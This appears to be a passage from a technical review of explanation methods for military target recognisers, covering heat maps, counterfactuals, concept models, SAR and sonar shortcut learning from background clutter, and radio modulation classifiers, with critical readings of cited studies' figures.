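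*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes this work as a collaboration between Rutgers University and GE Healthcare. The model looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung and a common battlefield injury, in chest X-rays. Seven radiology residents and a medical student took part in three blocks of eight cases, and the model was wrong in half of the cases. In the first block, participants diagnosed each X-ray themselves, studied the four examples with heat maps, saw the new X-ray's heat map, and then predicted the model's answer. They were right in six of the eight cases on average. Someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and expected the model to agree would have scored only four.

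The examples may not have caused this result, though. The heat map of the new X-ray showed the model's pixel-by-pixel estimate of whether the condition was present, so participants could often have worked out the answer from the heat map alone. The study also had no group without explanations.

In the other two blocks, participants saw the model's answer and decided whether to certify the model for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. One block included examples and the other only a heat map, but this made no reliable difference. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, participants said they certified the model because they agreed with it, which suggests they had made the same error.

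Turek reports that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition. Such predictions are a reasonable test of whether people understand a model, but they don't show whether people can diagnose a patient correctly. Similarly, an operator might learn to predict that a recogniser will label a certain shape "tank" and still not know whether the object is a tank.

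Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, ran a larger test, this time with a control group. Participants predicted which of two labels a model would give an everyday photograph. Without explanations, they mostly assumed the model would agree with them. Examples and heat maps together raised the share of correct predictions from 49.8% to 55.0%. Participants predicted more of the model's mistakes (44.0%, up from 32.5%) but fewer of its correct answers (78.9%, down from 85.3%).

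The overall gain depended on the experiment's mix of cases, which had twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If the same rates held for a recogniser that was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower the share of correct predictions from about 80% to 75%. They would raise it only for a recogniser that was wrong more than about 36% of the time. The explanations might still be worth using where a missed error does far more harm than a needless check.

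### The smallest change that flips the label

An operator might also ask what would have turned the label "tank" into "truck". If x is the original image and f is the model, the search for a counterfactual looks for a new image x′ that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = truck

Here d is the size of the change. Suppose that an invented recogniser gives a vehicle raw scores of 5 for tank and 1.5 for truck, and an engineer tries four visible edits:

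| Edit | Share of image changed | Tank | Truck | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0 | 1.5 | Tank |
| Replace tracks with wheels | 3% | 4.2 | 2.6 | Tank |
| Remove barrel | 1% | 2.4 | 2.9 | Truck |
| Replace turret with cargo bed | 8% | 0.8 | 4.6 | Truck |
| Replace mud with tarmac | 60% | 2.2 | 2.7 | Truck |

Removing the barrel is the smallest edit that changes the label, so the operator can check whether the long object is a gun barrel or perhaps a pole. Replacing the mud also changes the label and would expose a shortcut, but the search wouldn't return that edit because it alters 60 times as much of the image.

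In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend several counterfactuals per image. Their method blocks the changes it has already used, so each new search must find a different one. In one example, either darkening the hair or adding a beard changed a classifier's label from "blond" to "non-blond".

The table contains only edits that a person would think of. A computer that can alter any pixel will find a much smaller change. An image 224 pixels wide and high has 50,176 pixels. Suppose that shifting one pixel's brightness by one level out of 256, in the right direction, cuts the tank's lead over the truck by 0.0001 on average. Shifting every pixel this way cuts the lead by about 5, which is more than enough to erase the lead of 3.5. Using the earlier distance formula on brightness values, this change has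 a size of 224. Painting out a 500-pixel barrel, which changes each of its pixels by 60 levels, has a size of about 1,340. The search therefore selects the smaller change and produces a picture that looks exactly like the original tank. The two pictures differ only by faint noise, so comparing them doesn't explain anything to the operator.

Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) show that searching for one is formally the same as searching for a counterfactual, and they reject two common ways of separating them. Changing as few pixels as possible fails because a single changed pixel is often enough to make a network err, and that pixel explains no more than the noise does. Ruling out images that could not occur in the real world fails because altered images have fooled networks even after people printed and photographed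 them. Browne and Swift conclude that a counterfactual explains a decision only if the inputs it changes mean something to people. Telling someone that a bank would have lent to them if they earned £45,000 instead of £30,000 explains the decision because people know what income is.

Many current methods still require the new image to be realistic. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition q(x′) ≥ ε, where q(x′) is how probable the new image x′ is among real images of the new class, and ε is a chosen minimum. Nobody knows q exactly, so the method approximates it by training a generative model, which produces images like those in its training data.

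Realism helps, but Bender and colleagues warn that even a realistic edit can exploit a local quirk of the classifier. They prefer a crude picture that reveals the features the classifier uses to a beautiful one that doesn't. The generative model can also introduce unrelated changes. If it learned from photos of trucks on roads, it might replace the mud with tarmac while removing the barrel, and the operator couldn't tell which change had flipped the label. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a method that lets users switch named concepts on and off, then alters the relevant regions and preserves the rest of the image.

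### From pixels to concepts

In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and fellow engineers at the defence company Raytheon argue that operators need explanations in terms of concepts such as engines and tail fins. They consider an analyst who has to verify a recogniser's detections but is not an AI specialist. A heat map ranks pixels, but the analyst reasons about objects and their parts, and wants to know what the model found in the highlighted area.

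In their own trial, they trained a network to count aircraft engines in satellite images, as a stand-in for a recogniser whose internals a user couldn't inspect, and made Grad-CAM maps of its decisions. Some maps highlighted the wings, tail and engines, but others highlighted a single wing, or the edge of the image with almost none of the aircraft in it. Even the better maps couldn't show whether the network had counted the engines or inferred their number from the shape of the wings.

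One method, TCAV, starts with images that people have chosen to represent a concept, such as tracks. It finds the direction in the network's feature space that separates them from other images, then tests whether moving in that direction raises the class score. People have to collect those images, though, and may not think of the concept that matters. A later method, ACE, divides images into patches and groups those with similar features, so nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. But a group may not correspond to anything a person could name.

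Stramandinoli and colleagues propose connecting machine features to human terms through a knowledge graph, a store of facts about things and how they are related. For example, software might match a group of patches to the term "engine", then use the graph's facts about four-engined aircraft to explain the label "transport". They acknowledge that an expert still has to select the relevant part of the graph. They did not test the proposal on operators, so it remains a plausible idea about what analysts want.

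Designers can also build concepts into the recogniser. A concept bottleneck model estimates a value for each concept on a list and then computes the label from those values. If it gives "long barrel" a value of 0.9 and the operator can see that the object is a pole, the operator can set the value to zero and see whether the label changes, which a heat map does not allow. However, Nguyen and colleagues report that labelling the concepts is expensive, that the bottleneck can reduce accuracy, and that such models sometimes rely on shortcuts instead of using the concepts as people defined them. *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022) takes its concepts from a language model, which generates a list of visual descriptions for each class. The classifier picks the class whose descriptions best match the image, and the weak matches for the other classes show why it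 rejected them.

### Reasons in sentences

Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, could offer the most natural kind of explanation, because an operator could ask "Why is this a tank?" and then ask follow-up questions. Researchers have recently adapted them to military and satellite imagery, including radar images in *SARVLM* (2025).

In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) trained a language-vision model on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of mostly military vehicles. The model learned to produce captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank", and got about 98% of them right. When it was wrong, it almost always gave the complete caption of another vehicle. If it mistook a wheeled BTR-70 for a BMP-2, for example, the caption would also wrongly describe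 the vehicle as "tracked". When the researchers asked whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, the model nearly always responded with one of its captions.

The word "tracked" follows from the label, although it looks like evidence for it. Ramirez and colleagues recognise this and suggest making the model describe the vehicle before naming it. The description could then influence the label, though written reasons may still not reflect what the model used.

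Li, Xu and Mu (2025), in *Reframing SAR Target Recognition as Visual Reasoning*, had GPT-4o write reasons of roughly 110 to 200 words for labelling ships, aircraft and other objects in radar images. The model chose from three labels, one of which was correct. They instructed it to argue only for the label it chose and not to explain why it rejected the others, though a doubtful operator would want to know that. When the label was wrong, they tried again up to three times with different alternatives, and kept the reasons only once the label was right.

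Only 1.68% of the objects never received a correct label, but this is not an error rate, because three random guesses among three labels would include the right one about 70% of the time. Li and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave the right label once but the wrong one more often, with the same faulty reasoning each time. They plan to have experts check the reasons and to train new models on the results. Without that check, a new model could learn to write persuasive arguments for labels that the first model had reached by luck. GPT-4o is several generations old, and a newer model would probably need fewer attempts, but selecting reasons this way would still hide its failures.

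### An object from outside the training data

In the earlier example, a recogniser labels a combine harvester "tank" because it has no class for harvesters. A nearest-neighbour search will still return an example, because one of the stored images must be the closest. If the display shows the distance to that image, a large distance could warn the operator, but the network may also give an unfamiliar object features very close to those of a familiar one, which would make the distance small. Bayesian teaching would pick the examples that make "tank" seem the natural conclusion.

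A counterfactual would show how to turn the harvester into a truck, although it is neither a truck nor a tank. Requiring realism doesn't help, because the requirement applies only to the altered image. A concept model might give a high value to "long barrel" because of the pipe that unloads the grain, and have no concept for the cutting blades at the front.

A written explanation could in principle be that the image doesn't support any label. *IFShip* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a ship classifier that first checks whether an image is good enough to identify the ship's type, and gives a reason if it isn't. On test images like those in its training data, it left 398 of 2,053 unlabelled and labelled about 94% of the rest correctly. When the researchers made it label every image, its accuracy was 85%, because it got only about half of the previously unlabelled images right. Leaving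 those images unlabelled therefore prevented about as many correct labels as wrong ones.

After training the model on images they describe as drone views, they tested it on 4,534 satellite images from another collection. It classified all of them as suitable, and its accuracy fell to 67%. The best competing classifier reached only 40%, so the images were hard for all the classifiers. But an operator who relied on the model to refuse unsuitable images would have had no warning that it was now wrong about one time in three.

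## What changes when the image comes from radar or sonar?

When a heat map colours part of a photograph red, the operator still has to recognise what is there, such as a turret or some mud. People without special training often can't do this with a radar or sonar image, because a tank in a radar image doesn't look like a tank.

### Bright points, shadows and speckle

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving antenna, usually on an aircraft or satellite, and combines the echoes into an image. The brightness of each pixel shows how strongly that spot reflected the pulses.

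Corners where metal plates meet send back strong echoes, while a smooth plate tilted away from the radar reflects the pulse elsewhere and looks dark. According to *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026), a vehicle or aircraft therefore appears as separate bright points, called scattering centres, without the continuous texture and outline it has in a photograph. The target also casts a shadow behind it, where the pulses couldn't reach. Grainy noise called speckle covers the whole image because each pixel adds up echoes from many small reflectors, such as blades of grass, and these echoes reinforce each other in some pixels and cancel out in others.

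The radar places echoes by distance, so the top of a tall object can appear shifted towards the antenna. Some pulses bounce between the vehicle and the ground before returning, and produce echoes where there is no object. Zhou and colleagues add that a small change in viewing direction, or in the depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down), can change which scattering centres dominate, so two images of the same tank may have different bright points.

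Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, note that an untrained person can't tell different targets apart in SAR images. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that an analyst may need months of training and years of practice.

If a faithful heat map highlights three bright points at one end of a vehicle, the operator may be unable to tell which part of the vehicle they came from. Red areas outside the vehicle are ambiguous too. In a photograph they suggest that the model used a shortcut, but in a SAR image they may cover the vehicle's shadow, which is good evidence of its shape. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, cites a 2018 experiment by Heiligers and Huizing in which ten types of vehicle were identified from shadows alone with 77.0% accuracy. Red on the ground beside the vehicle may mark either grass or an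 echo that bounced off the vehicle.

### Sonar has the same problem

An imaging sonar sends sound towards the seabed at a shallow angle. An object reflects it and appears as a bright highlight, usually with a shadow behind it. Synthetic aperture sonar combines echoes from successive positions, much as SAR does, to produce a sharper image. Sonar images have a lower resolution than photographs, and noise from ships and other sources blurs them (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024, *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). A mine may appear as little more than a highlight and a shadow, and a rock of the same size may look very similar.

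They used LIME to explain a classifier of 2,989 images from side-scan sonar, an older type of sonar that doesn't combine echoes in this way. LIME hides patches of similar brightness, so it will tend to put an object's highlight and shadow in separate patches, although it may take both to identify the object. The images also came from several public collections. One supplied all 167 mines and another all 1,334 fish, and neither supplied anything else. A network could therefore learn to recognise the collection, perhaps by its contrast, instead of the mine.

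*A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment* evaluates heat maps as an aid for sonar operators. It reports that the mine warfare community has been slow to accept recognisers, even when they perform almost as well as human experts.

### Recognising a vehicle by its field

Most research on radar recognisers relies on MSTAR, a collection of vehicle images that US military laboratories produced in 1995 and 1996. The standard test has ten classes: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Engineers train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

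That figure is misleading because the test images show the vehicles on much the same ground as the training images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, note that the scenes are all flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echoes. If one vehicle stood on wetter grass in both sets, the echoes from the grass would be enough to identify it. Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that several recognisers owed their high scores to such background echoes, which radar engineers call clutter.

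A network might also use the collection site as a clue. In the version of the dataset that Ramirez and colleagues used, three of the vehicles came from Redstone Arsenal and the rest from Eglin Air Force Base, so a network that recognised a Redstone image would have only three vehicles to choose from. Their model's main errors involved two of the Redstone vehicles, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. The researchers suspect a bias from the site or from the software that converted those images.

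Belloni and colleagues measured the effect by blacking out the vehicle, its shadow or the clutter in the test images. Their network had trained on complete images. This table gives the percentage it labelled correctly, for all ten classes and for three of them:

| Visible areas | All classes | BTR-70 | Bulldozer | Anti-aircraft gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65 | 98 | 15 | 72 |
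| Vehicle and shadow | 33 | 5 | 87 | 99 |
| Shadow and clutter | 27 | 29 | 0 | 4 |
| Vehicle only | 34 | 6 | 88 | 99 |
| Shadow only | 16 | 2 | 80 | 4 |
| Clutter only | 23 | 70 | 0 | 4 |

The network recognised the anti-aircraft gun from the vehicle alone. It recognised 70% of the BTR-70 images from the background clutter alone, but only 6% from the vehicle alone. It classifies complete images of both vehicles almost perfectly, so the usual accuracy figure doesn't show this difference.

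Some of the errors may come from the blacking-out itself, because the network had never seen an image with a region blacked out. Shadows are already dark, so blacking them out changes the image least, which may partly explain why it reduced accuracy the least. The network labelled 97% of the truck images correctly from clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that "truck" may have been its default label for uncertain cases.

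Li and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the same three areas. They filled the hidden areas with faint noise instead of black, so that hiding a shadow would make a difference. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the largest clutter share and the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, and the vehicle accounted for only 27% of its total. AM-CNN was 97.2% accurate, with 53% from the vehicle. Choosing between these two networks by accuracy would therefore favor the one that relied more on clutter.

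They call this reliance "non-causality", because the grass has no bearing on what the vehicle is. One cause is the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of its surroundings:

ratio = 20 × log₁₀(vehicle brightness / clutter brightness)

The ratio of a vehicle's brightness to that of the ground around it, called clutter, is measured in decibels (dB). A vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a ratio of about 12 dB. In MSTAR, the average ratio differs between classes but is similar in the training and test images, so a network can use it as a clue to the class. Li and colleagues brightened or darkened the clutter to give every image a random ratio between 11 and 14 dB. This reduced the clutter's contribution to the networks' decisions, but the larger networks still used it, apparently because the change preserved its texture.

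Some of this "clutter" may be evidence of the vehicle, because the outlines came from computer models of the vehicles and don't always fit the images. Belloni and colleagues also point out that echoes that bounce off a vehicle can land outside it. Shaya's experiment largely answers this objection. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image and trained a network on the remaining frame, which was only 16 pixels wide. The network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles, compared with 10% for random guessing. Blanking out a square only 64 pixels wide gave 74.9%, so the clue was not concentrated next to the vehicle.

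### Newer data and new scenes

ATRNet-STAR is a newer and much larger collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced it, criticises MSTAR for its background correlation and ideal collection conditions. Shaya repeated his tests on it, training a separate network for each kind of input:

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle only | Background only | Random guessing |
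|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 98.5% | 73.3% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% | 6.9% | 2.5% |

"Vehicle only" means a square around the vehicle, so it includes a little ground. When training and testing used the same scenes, the background helped slightly. In new scenes, the case that matters to a unit arriving somewhere new, removing the background raised accuracy by eight points. Accuracy was still under a third, so most of the failure has some other cause.

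*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that training on the vehicle alone gave significantly better results even on MSTAR. In Shaya's figures for the standard test, however, the vehicle alone did slightly worse than the whole image.

Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle removed, against 73.3% for the network in the table, which was first trained on ordinary photographs. He concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. But a network trained only on backgrounds has nothing else to use, so this result shows how much it can extract from them, not how much it would rely on them if the vehicle were visible. The new scenes are better evidence of reliance, and there removing the background raised SARATR-X's accuracy from 16.8% to 26.1%, a slightly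 larger gain than the other network's.

A faithful heat map can show an engineer this kind of shortcut. Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten MSTAR classes. However, covering the vehicle and measuring accuracy again gives a number for the whole test set that people can understand without interpreting a radar image.

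### A vehicle seen from a new angle

Shaya also measured how much the depression angle matters, using 230 training images of each vehicle. When the nearest training angle was 15° away from the test angle, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at a gap of 30° and 26% at 45°.

Adding training images for only some of the vehicles created a worse problem. A network trained only on images at 15° got 22.4% right when tested at 60°. Shaya then added images at 60° for 30 of the 40 vehicles. Accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the network labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. It seems to have learned that any image at 60° must show a vehicle it was trained on at that angle.

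An operator would have little reason to suspect this, because the network correctly identified 68.6% of the 30 vehicles at that angle. Showing the operator similar examples might make the error more convincing, since the closest stored image would probably be a different vehicle from the same angle.

Shaya proposes a simple safeguard in which software compares the radar's known viewing angle with the angles in the training images for each candidate vehicle, and sends the image to an analyst if the gap is large. He hasn't tested this with analysts, but it needs no heat map and gives a warning they could understand. *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, by Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, addresses the related problem of classes missing from the training data, using a measure of interpretability based on LIME.

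Simulated images could fill some of the gaps. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a simulator that produces 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. But recognisers trained on simulated images tend to do poorly on real ones, according to the paper.

### Explanations designed for radar

Several groups have built explanation methods specifically for SAR. *PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a recogniser for commanders who must decide whether a vehicle is friendly or hostile. The recogniser's graph neural network treats each pixel as a point connected to its eight neighbours and repeatedly combines the values of connected points. The display lists the most likely classes with their probabilities and shows in red the pixels that contributed most.

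The recogniser scored 99.2% on MSTAR. Wijeratne and colleagues call this the best result in their comparison, although one of their tables lists a rival at 99.3%. They didn't measure whether the red pixels actually affected the recogniser's output, and they report no trial with commanders or analysts.

They found that correct labels rested mainly on the vehicle and its shadow, while wrong ones often rested on the background, and they advise decision-makers to be careful in such cases. A commander doesn't know which labels are wrong, so this advice is useful only if red pixels in the background reliably indicate an error. The paper doesn't report how often such pixels also appear with correct labels, but the BTR-70 results from Belloni and colleagues suggest that this could be common on MSTAR.

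In the paper's two examples of errors, the probabilities of the wrong and right labels were close. The recogniser labelled a BTR-70 as a BMP-2 with a probability of 46.4%, against 39.2% for the right answer, and a T-72 as a BRDM-2 with 26.6%, against 25.4%. In the example of a correct label, the gap was wider, at 52.6% to 33.5%. Three examples are too few to establish a rule, but a commander might have doubted both errors from the probabilities, without looking at the red pixels.

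Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, try to give the explanation a physical meaning. They use a standard model in which each scattering centre has a position, a length and a frequency dependence, written α. The strength of its echo is proportional to:

(f / f_c)^α

Here f is the radio frequency and f_c is the middle of the radar's frequency range. If α is 1, a frequency 10% higher gives a 10% stronger echo, and if α is 0, the frequency makes no difference. α and the length together indicate a shape. When α is 1, a length above zero suggests two plates meeting at an angle, and a length of zero suggests a corner where three plates meet.

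The method sorts an image's scattering centres into groups, usually six. The first stage trains the network to split its features into parts that match those groups. The second uses a mathematical procedure to separate the parts more cleanly. A single layer then multiplies each part by a weight and adds the results to choose the class. Wang and colleagues compare this to recognising an apple as 0.35 × red + 0.40 × round + 0.25 × small.

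Wang and colleagues measured how closely the parts reproduced the network's original features, and found small errors. Accuracy reached 99.96% on MSTAR, 90.67% on a set of aircraft and 85.14% on a set of six ship types, although it was zero for one of those types, general cargo ships. They report no test with operators, who would have to know what a heavily weighted "cylinder" represents, since it could be a gun barrel or a fuel drum. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* similarly criticises scattering centres in general because they aren't linked to particular parts of the target.

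Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, adapted Grad-CAM for radar images. Their method, MS-CAM, weights each feature map as a whole and each cell within it. It also multiplies each map by the radar image, a step called self-matching. They trained a network on 3,200 satellite radar images of three types of ship and of aircraft, then compared the heat maps from six methods on 14 images. MS-CAM's maps covered the targets most completely and had the least background noise, while Grad-CAM's spread beyond the targets and sometimes highlighted the background.

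Sun and colleagues judged the maps by eye, without testing them with operators or measuring their faithfulness. Their result is hard to interpret because the self-matching step favours bright pixels, whether or not the network relied on them. For example, a patch of dark sea might have a brightness of 0.1 and a feature-map value of 0.8, while part of a ship has a brightness of 0.9 and a feature-map value of 0.3. Multiplying the two values gives 0.08 for the sea and 0.27 for the ship, so the heat map would highlight the ship even though the network responded more strongly to the sea.

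The same step almost erases shadows, which are dark, even though shadows were enough for Belloni and colleagues' network to recognise 80% of the bulldozers. Sun and colleagues treat Grad-CAM's highlighting of the background as a fault in the map, probably caused by how radar images form. It may be a fault, but the results on MSTAR suggest that the network may have been using the background and that Grad-CAM showed this correctly.

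## How are classifiers of radio signals explained?

Classifiers of radio signals do three jobs. Modulation classification identifies how a signal encodes its data. Type recognition identifies the kind of radar or radio that sent it, and might warn a crew that a missile-guidance radar is tracking them. RF (radio frequency) fingerprinting, also called specific emitter identification, identifies an individual transmitter by tiny flaws in its hardware, so an analyst could follow the same radio from place to place.

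Most experiments on explaining radio signal classifiers concern modulation or fingerprinting. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (2020) calls explanations extremely important for recognising valuable targets and types of jamming, but no experiment on explaining a classifier of radar types has been found.

### Four phases as points on a plane

AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, write a transmitted signal as:

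x(t) = I × cos(2πf₀t) + Q × sin(2πf₀t)

Here f₀ is the transmission frequency, t is time, and I and Q are the two numbers in an I/Q sample. Changing I and Q changes the wave's strength and its phase, which is how far the wave is through its cycle.

A common modulation called QPSK sends two bits at a time by choosing one of four phases. On a constellation diagram, which plots I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis, the four phases are the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Noise and imperfect hardware move the points, so a receiver might record (0.9, 0.1), (−0.1, 1.1), (−1.0, −0.2) and (0.1, −0.9). Four clusters at the same distance from the centre suggest QPSK, while two clusters on opposite sides suggest BPSK, which uses only two phases.

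A spectrogram plots time against frequency and colours each cell by the signal's strength. It shows a signal's bandwidth, centre frequency and burst timing, as *RF-GPT* (2026) notes. But the usual version leaves out phase, and the four QPSK points differ only in phase.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Radio*, measured how much the choice of picture matters. They trained a general vision-language model on images of 57 modulations, then asked it to choose the right one from ten options. These are its scores on signals without noise:

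| Modulation | Spectrogram | I/Q trace over time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-based, such as QPSK | 33% | 95% | 93% |
| OFDM, which uses many frequencies at once | 89% | 43% | 88% |
| All 57 | 78% | 77% | 89% |

The choice of picture also limits the explanation. A heat map on a spectrogram can't highlight a phase pattern that the spectrogram doesn't contain.

### Scores on samples, frequencies and points

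The methods that make heat maps of photographs also work on radio signals, since a network treats a recording as a grid of numbers. They can score each time sample or each cell of a spectrogram, but the scores can be hard to interpret. For example, *Time series saliency maps* (2025) describes a classifier that separates simple waves by frequency. Scores on time samples highlighted points at regular intervals, which didn't make clear what the classifier was using. Scores on frequencies made this clear by highlighting only the 1 Hz component.

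In *Visualizing Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classifier*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) plotted the scores on the constellation diagram, with important samples in red. They used RadioML2016.10a, a public set of simulated signals with 11 modulations and 128 samples per signal. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0 dB, where signal and noise have equal power, to 18 dB, where the signal has about 63 times the power of the noise. At 18 dB, their two convolutional networks were about 86% and 92% accurate, and a recurrent network, which reads the samples in order, reached 92%.

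The convolutional networks responded to the signal's movement between constellation points or around them. The recurrent network responded to samples close to the points, and Huang and colleagues compare this to the knowledge of human experts. However, they used Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks and a masking method for the recurrent one, so part of the difference may come from the explanation methods. They tried the masking method on the more accurate convolutional network, but the calculation did not converge.

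The masking method looks for the samples whose removal does most damage to the score. It gives each sample i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and replaces the sample's value xᵢ with:

(1 − wᵢ) × xᵢ + ξ × wᵢ

A weight of 1 replaces the sample completely with the filler value ξ. The method then chooses weights that make this total as small as possible:

y + λ₁ × Σ |wᵢ| + λ₂ × Σ |wᵢ₊₁ − wᵢ|³

Here y is the classifier's score for its original label on the altered signal. The second term discourages hiding many samples, and the third abrupt changes between neighbours. Huang and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ partly by looking for maps that were smooth and made physical sense, so the map's resemblance to expert knowledge is less surprising.

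### What happens when zeros replace a signal

A run of zeros in a recording would require the transmitter to be off and the receiver to have no noise, which never happens in practice. The sudden cut to zero also spreads energy across neighbouring frequencies in the spectrogram. Huang and colleagues call an input with zeros unnatural and use a constant, ξ = 0.01, instead, but a constant has no noise either.

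A statistic from signal theory, the fourth-order cumulant, shows how much damage zeros can do. With each sample written as a complex number x = I + iQ, where i² = −1, one version is:

C = mean(|x|⁴) − |mean(x²)|² − 2 × [mean(|x|²)]²

|x| is the sample's distance from the centre of the constellation. All four QPSK points have a distance of 1, so the first term is 1 and the last is 2. Their squares are 1, −1, 1 and −1, which average zero. C is therefore 1 − 0 − 2 = −1. Both BPSK points have a square of 1, so C is 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. For pure random noise, C is 0.

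If an engineer replaces half the samples of a QPSK signal with zeros, leaving equal numbers of the four points, the averages of |x|⁴ and |x|² both fall to 0.5. C then becomes 0.5 − 0 − 2 × 0.25 = 0, the same as for noise. A classifier that relied on this statistic would stop recognising QPSK whichever half the engineer replaced, so the fall in its score would not show which samples mattered.

Filling the gap with realistic noise or part of another signal avoids the unnatural silence but may add evidence for a different label. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), which uses Shapley values on I/Q samples, reports that no single replacement suits every case and that averaging over several takes a lot of computation.

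### Checking a label against signal theory

*Large Language Models Can Perform Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) notes that the fourth-order cumulant can in theory separate BPSK, QPSK and several more complex modulations. If the network labelled a signal QPSK, an analyst could calculate this cumulant for the signal, after correcting for signal strength. A value near −2 would be a good reason to doubt the label.

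This checks the label but doesn't show what the network used. To find that out, an engineer could generate signals with different values of C, keep their other properties as similar as possible, and see whether the network's score changes with C. No published test of this kind on a trained network has been found.

The statistic can also fail in the same way as the network. Huang and colleagues cut their 128-sample signals in half and retrained a network on the pieces, which lowered its accuracy from 92% to 90%. One piece of a QPSK signal moved between only two of the four points, and the network labelled it BPSK. If the two points were opposite each other, C would also be −2, as it is for BPSK. Each piece contained only about eight symbols. Eight random symbols will use at most two of the four phases about 2.3% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% for sixteen. The heat map helped explain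 this mistake, but the constellation diagram alone would have shown two clusters, and the remedy is to record for longer.

Engineers can also build signal theory into the classifier. Wong and McPherson (2021), in *Explainable Neural Network-based Modulation Classification via Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a model in which one network estimates five properties of a signal and another identifies the modulation from them. The properties are whether the signal is analogue, whether its amplitude, phase or frequency carries the data, and how many symbols it uses. On simulated signals in nine classes, at 0 to 20 dB, the best version was 87.2% accurate, compared with 86.2% for an ordinary network.

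That version trained both networks together, and its estimates no longer distinguished 16 symbols from 64. Training them separately gave better estimates and an accuracy of 86.7%, half a point lower, but it was more accurate at noise levels outside the training range (71.5% against 68.8%). For an analyst who will read the estimates, more reliable ones seem worth the half-point loss. The estimates show what the first network inferred about the signal, but not which samples led to that inference.

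Written reasons are easier to produce than to check. Zou and colleagues print one example, in which their model correctly identified FM from an I/Q trace and gave as a reason "harmonics spaced at intervals corresponding to the fundamental frequency". They call this reasonable, but the trace did not show harmonics directly, as a spectrum would. The model's training included no explanations, and the paper reports no test of whether its reasons are correct. The model's accuracy also fell as noise increased, from about 86% at 35 dB to 62% at 10 dB, even when it was given both pictures.

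*RF-Analyzer* (2026) compares written descriptions of spectrograms with measured facts, such as the signal's bandwidth and whether it overlaps another signal. The most common false statements in the descriptions were that no signal was present when one was clearly visible, and that the signal used a technology that didn't fit its frequency band. An analyst with the spectrogram on the screen could catch the first kind immediately.

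### A fingerprint that belongs to more than the transmitter

Fingerprinting has a shortcut problem of its own, because no receiver records a transmitter's flaws in isolation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication*, describe the observed fingerprint as:

Φ[ R( H(x) + n ) ]

The transmitted signal x already carries the effects of the hardware flaws. H is the channel, which covers everything that happens to the signal on its way to the receiver, such as reflections from walls and vehicles. Noise, n, comes next, then the receiver's hardware and processing, R. Φ extracts the fingerprint. If H or R differs from one transmitter's recordings to another's, a network can identify the transmitters in a test by learning those differences.

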